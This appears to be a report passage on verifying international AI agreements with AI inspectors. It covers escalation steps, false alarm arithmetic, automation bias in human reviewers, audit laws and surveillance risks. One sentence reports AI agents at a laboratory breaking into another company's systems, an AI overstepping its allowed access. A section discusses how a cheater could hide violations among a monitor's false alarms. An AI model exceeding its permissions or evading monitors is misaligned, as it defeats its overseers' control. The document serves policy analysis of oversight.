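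The second inspector should also reach its answer without seeing the first one's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which a language model looking for security holes in software may rely too much on the results of an ordinary scanning program. One remedy it tests is making the model commit to an answer before it sees those results.

### Six steps from a flag to a decision

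Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recommends that states agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow from one. Cankaya wants an escalation procedure that reliably ends by attributing each mismatch to either a technical error or malice, but he leaves the details open. For the rule that a human must approve every AI-designed experiment, the procedure could look like this:

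| Step | Who decides | What secrets it exposes | What ends the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic recheck of the record and its signatures | Software that both parties approved | None outside the sealed machine | The recheck finds a valid approval or a reading error |
| 2. A different model reads the record | The same software, under an agreed voting rule | One more short answer | The second model finds no violation |
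| 3. Limited disclosure | The inspected party, which chooses what to show | The approval or a few lines of the job record | The document explains the flag and matches an earlier commitment |
| 4. Human inspection | The verifying party, up to an agreed number of times a year | The job's code and logs, and the names of staff, to a few inspectors | The inspectors are satisfied that the job complied |
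| 5. Joint technical finding | Experts from both sides, perhaps with a neutral chair | The evidence to the experts, and only their conclusion to the governments | The experts agree on an innocent cause |
| 6. Political decision | The governments | Whatever they reveal to justify their response | They agree on a response or accept the remaining doubt |

The early steps take little effort and reveal almost nothing, so they should clear most flags. In the example, the audit begins with about 32 flags. If the second model's errors are independent, fewer than two flags reach the third step on average. If the second model repeats half of the false alarms, about 16 flags reach that step, and the laboratory has to open its files far more often.

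The second step will also discard about a tenth of the real violations that reach it. The parties could check whether it is discarding more by sending a small random sample of the cleared flags to human inspectors.

The parties also need to agree on a consequence for refusing to cooperate, because otherwise a cheater could stop any inquiry by staying silent. If the inspected party declines to disclose anything at the third step, the case could go straight to human inspection. If the party also refuses to admit the inspectors, that could count as a breach.

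Each step also needs a deadline. Daley points out that discovering a banned training run after the developer has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. He suggests a rapid process for challenges and graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections or the loss of reciprocal access to markets. A state may be more willing to report a minor breach if the response is a month of extra inspections rather than the end of the agreement.

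### Fault or cheating

When a replayed computation gives a different answer from the one on record, inspectors can't tell from the mismatch alone what caused it. The laboratory may have altered the record, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. Cheaters have little to fear if states accept every excuse about faulty equipment, but the agreement will soon collapse if states treat every fault as cheating.

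A laboratory's AI agents may also break a rule without anyone at the company intending it, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. The laboratory would still be responsible, but the sensible response might be to make it fix its controls. The threat of punishment may not deter an agent, because deterrence works only if the cheater cares about being caught.

Patterns across many cases can help separate these causes. A faulty machine should produce mismatches in all kinds of work, and the mismatches should stop when someone replaces the machine. Cheating is more likely to be concentrated in jobs where the cheater would benefit from it. If 20 mismatches in a month all involve experiments on new training methods, and customer traffic on the same chips has none, a hardware fault is an unlikely explanation.

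Critics of Cankaya's design have objected that a cheater could hide among the false alarms by keeping its violations few enough to blend in, while the verifying party got used to mistaken flags and learned to dismiss anomalies. They add that no later procedure can fully fix this, because the inspector's false alarm rate limits what anyone can conclude from its flags. Cankaya's paper partly answers these objections. He would test for typical false alarms in advance and set a budget for faults that the inspected party could trigger on purpose, beyond which the other side would become suspicious. He treats the political side of an investigation as a separate matter.

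Whether a budget works depends on how independent the checks are. In the example, the first inspector would raise about 360 flags at a compliant laboratory over a year of monthly audits, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 19. The cheating laboratory would add only 18 true flags, too few to stand out. An independent second check would cut the totals to about four flags a year for the compliant laboratory and about 20 for the cheating one, a difference that chance would be unlikely to explain. If the second model repeated half of the false alarms, the totals would be about 182 and 198, and the cheating laboratory would again not stand out.

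The objection is therefore strong if the parties use a single inspector or two that make similar mistakes, and much weaker if the two make different mistakes. It still has some force against two different inspectors, because a cheater could learn which innocent records confuse both and make its violations resemble them. The parties should record flags by type and keep investigating each common type until they know what causes it.

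### How much doubt is acceptable

No procedure will remove all doubt, so somebody has to decide how much to tolerate. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven.

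Daley argues that each number reflected a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept, weighed against the risk that inspectors would spy, and that neither came from science. The talks also stalled over treaty language and inspection procedures. The treaty the countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

The same choice arises with an AI inspector's finding. Let p be the probability that a flagged laboratory really broke the rule, M the harm of letting a real violation pass, and A the harm of a false accusation. An accusation makes sense if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means:

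**p > A ÷ (A + M)**

A government that thinks a missed violation is 19 times as harmful as a false accusation should make an accusation when the probability of a violation is above 5 percent. One that thinks they are equally harmful should wait until the probability is above 50 percent. If the evidence puts the probability at 8 percent, the first government should make an accusation and the second should not, even if they agree on every technical fact.

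Politicians can also use real uncertainty to block an agreement they dislike. In theory, a state could evade a nuclear test ban by muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. In the test-ban debate, opponents assumed that this would be easy and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects similar arguments about how large a hidden AI training run inspectors must be able to find, how reliably and how soon.

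He also describes a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home cite the doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access. Better AI tools can make this worse, because they also extract more secrets from whatever the inspected state reveals.

Daley suggests that the two sides test inspection methods together before their positions harden, using agreed assumptions about the cheater and publishing the range of uncertainty. An international group of scientists did something similar for detecting nuclear tests, but took two decades. For AI, he wants short cycles of testing that could begin unofficially. This joint testing could settle whether an inspector's false alarm rate is 1 percent or 5 percent, but governments would still have to decide which rate to accept.

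### Who should run the inspector

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has data on 99 inspection arrangements in just over 30 arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish three models for who does the inspecting: states inspect each other, a treaty creates a new organisation, or an existing organisation does the job.

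Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that the number of parties to an agreement largely predicts who inspects. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. For example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while their Soviet counterparts watched a plant in Utah. In agreements among more parties, the parties inspected each other in only 53 percent of arrangements, while 26 percent used a body created by the treaty and 21 percent used an outside body.

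These precedents suggest that the United States and China would each want to run an AI inspector at the other's laboratories. Both could use the same approved package of model, instructions and tools, so that a disagreement would point to tampering or different evidence. A treaty with dozens of members would need a common organisation, since hundreds of pairs of states could not easily arrange separate inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. Such bodies have also used remote monitoring, which resembles an AI inspector reading records every day, at eight or nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

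Neutral bodies also do most challenge inspections, the kind a state demands when it suspects a violation. Chennery and colleagues found that these bodies ran 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, but only 21 percent of all arrangements. The sample is small, and it shows what states agreed to, which may differ from what worked.

States often hesitate to demand a challenge inspection, especially if the suspect has a powerful protector. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual computing activity should trigger one automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. But if every flag from the first inspector triggered an inspection, each audit in the example would lead to about 30 needless inspections. Only flags confirmed by an independent check should trigger an inspection.

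An international body would also struggle to hire enough people who understand AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. An AI inspector would reduce how much experts have to read, but the body would still need a few people who could challenge the inspector's findings.

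Of the Uppsala groups, Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation for a future treaty with many members, while Chennery and colleagues would start with agreements between governments and laboratories and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Starting with those agreements seems more practical, because no such treaty exists and governments could start learning from domestic inspections now.

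### Whether human reviewers really review

Most proposals have a person check the AI inspector's findings before anyone acts on them. This protects the inspected party only if the person is willing and able to disagree with the AI. People tend to rely too much on automated advice (automation bias), which leads them to accept wrong advice and miss problems the machine did not flag.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes several cases in which automated advice affected people's judgment. Flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions in response to a tool that predicted risk, but later drifted back towards their old habits.

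The effort required also affects how well people review an AI system's findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. Reading a laboratory's code takes far more work than approving a flag, so a tired reviewer has a strong reason to approve the flag without reading the code.

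Experts seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts do tasks from their own field. Three other studies of experts working in their own field found only weak signs of bias. A trained inspector with time and a professional reputation to protect may therefore be better at resisting an AI's mistaken finding than most people in these experiments.

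Reviewers may learn to dismiss every flag if only 8 percent are true and the rest are false alarms. If 82 percent are true, agreeing will usually be right, so reviewers may stop checking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to give useful help to human judges who can see the output of an AI system that is usually but not always right.

Simple changes to the procedure can help keep reviewers from relying too much on the AI inspector. Reviewers could receive flagged and unflagged records mixed together and write down their verdict on each before seeing the inspector's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that deciding first reduces over-reliance. The parties could also test each reviewer, using a method like that of *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In that study, participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile before and after receiving advice, some of it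 wrong. A similar test could show which reviewers often abandon a correct verdict to follow the inspector and therefore add little protection.

### Reasons that someone can contest

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A finding such as "Job 4417 started at 02:10, and the first approval that matches its code is dated 09:35" is therefore more useful than the unsupported claim "This job appears to be unauthorised research", because a reviewer can check it in a minute and the laboratory has something specific to answer.

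The accused laboratory should be told which record the inspector flagged, which part of the rule the inspector applied and which passages it relied on. The laboratory should be able to submit missing evidence, and someone who did not make the original finding should consider its reply. In designs such as Rowstron's, only the inspected party can decrypt the inspector's reasons, so the laboratory has to show them to someone else if it wants to prove them wrong.

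Someone also has to be accountable for a false finding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a test called tracing, which a decision passes if it can be traced back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A reviewer who approves 200 flags an hour would fail this test, even if they signed each one.

An agreement could make each party responsible for the part of the process it controls, so that governments could not blame the model for their decisions. The organisation that runs the inspector would answer for its settings and known error rates, the person who signs a finding would answer for having examined the evidence, and the government would answer for its response. If a state imposed penalties and the finding turned out to be wrong, the agreement could require that state to lift them and publish a correction.

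### What audit laws allow

Illinois has the first US state law that requires outside audits of frontier AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audits begin in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

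The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* neither authorises nor forbids AI tools in an audit. Several provisions would still affect their use:

- The auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, which would presumably include any AI inspector.
- A lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results, so a person remains answerable for them.
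- The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may ban copying, removing or retaining it and may insist that the review take place on its premises.
- Developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to verify.

The rule on copying could be a serious obstacle because it might prevent an auditor from sending records to a model on another company's servers. The auditor would then have to bring a model into the building or use the developer's own. The Act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but it does not address whether an auditor may rely on the developer's model to judge the developer.

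An unfavourable audit does not automatically lead to a penalty. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A finding from an AI inspector could prompt the attorney general to sue, but the developer could contest the evidence in court.

California passed two relevant laws in September 2026. Starting in 2029, AI auditors must join a state registry before they can carry out the audits covered by the first law, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must be independent and provide a signed statement that they followed the law. The state can remove those who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general. Under the second law, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency designates expert organisations to assess AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's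 office describes that scheme as voluntary. Neither summary mentions a rule for or against AI-produced findings, but the working groups that will help set standards under the second law could write one.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to a model, including its source code. The article does not address whether those experts may rely on an AI inspector. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply, so an AI inspector's verdict would be of little use to it without reasons. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but an AI inspector of laboratories may not count as one.

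These laws allow the use of AI inspectors but give their findings no special legal status. Regulators could usefully require auditors to report an AI inspector's measured error rates and to state which findings a person checked independently.

### When inspection becomes surveillance

An AI inspector that can find an unapproved experiment in a laboratory's messages only has to be asked a different question to find who criticised the chief executive, who is looking for another job and who spoke to a journalist. Companies that already record their employees' screens and keystrokes would have a tool that could read all of those recordings.

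Inspection also exposes users, because an inspector checking for fraud or covert influence campaigns has to read what people ask the model. A sample of 3,000 conversations a day comes to more than a million a year, many of them about health, money or family. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, about 30 innocent people a day would have a private conversation flagged, and some of those conversations would go to a human reader. A government could also add criticism of its leaders to the list of forbidden purposes and use the same equipment to find dissidents.

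Whistleblowers are one of the best safeguards against hidden projects. The Illinois law requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and bars retaliation against those responsible for handling safety incidents when they report them. But anonymity offers little protection if managers can ask an AI system whose writing style matches the report.

Even behind an information barrier, a one-word answer of "true" can identify a person if the question names them. An agreement could therefore ban questions about named individuals unless an earlier finding justified them. It could also require the machine to remove names before the inspector reads a record, and let staff representatives see a log of the questions. The company's managers should not be able to use the inspector for their own searches.

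Daley proposes a broader requirement, which he calls filterability. The inspection system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else it could reveal, and the inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He thinks nobody has yet shown that this can work against a hostile state. Even harmless-looking data can become revealing later, when someone combines it with other records or analyses it with a better model.

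He therefore recommends limiting how long the data is kept, although the parties need old records for later rechecks. The parties could keep job records and code for years while deleting users' conversations and private staff messages after a few months. This would protect the people least involved in any violation, but it would give a cheater a reason to hide evidence in the messages that are deleted first.
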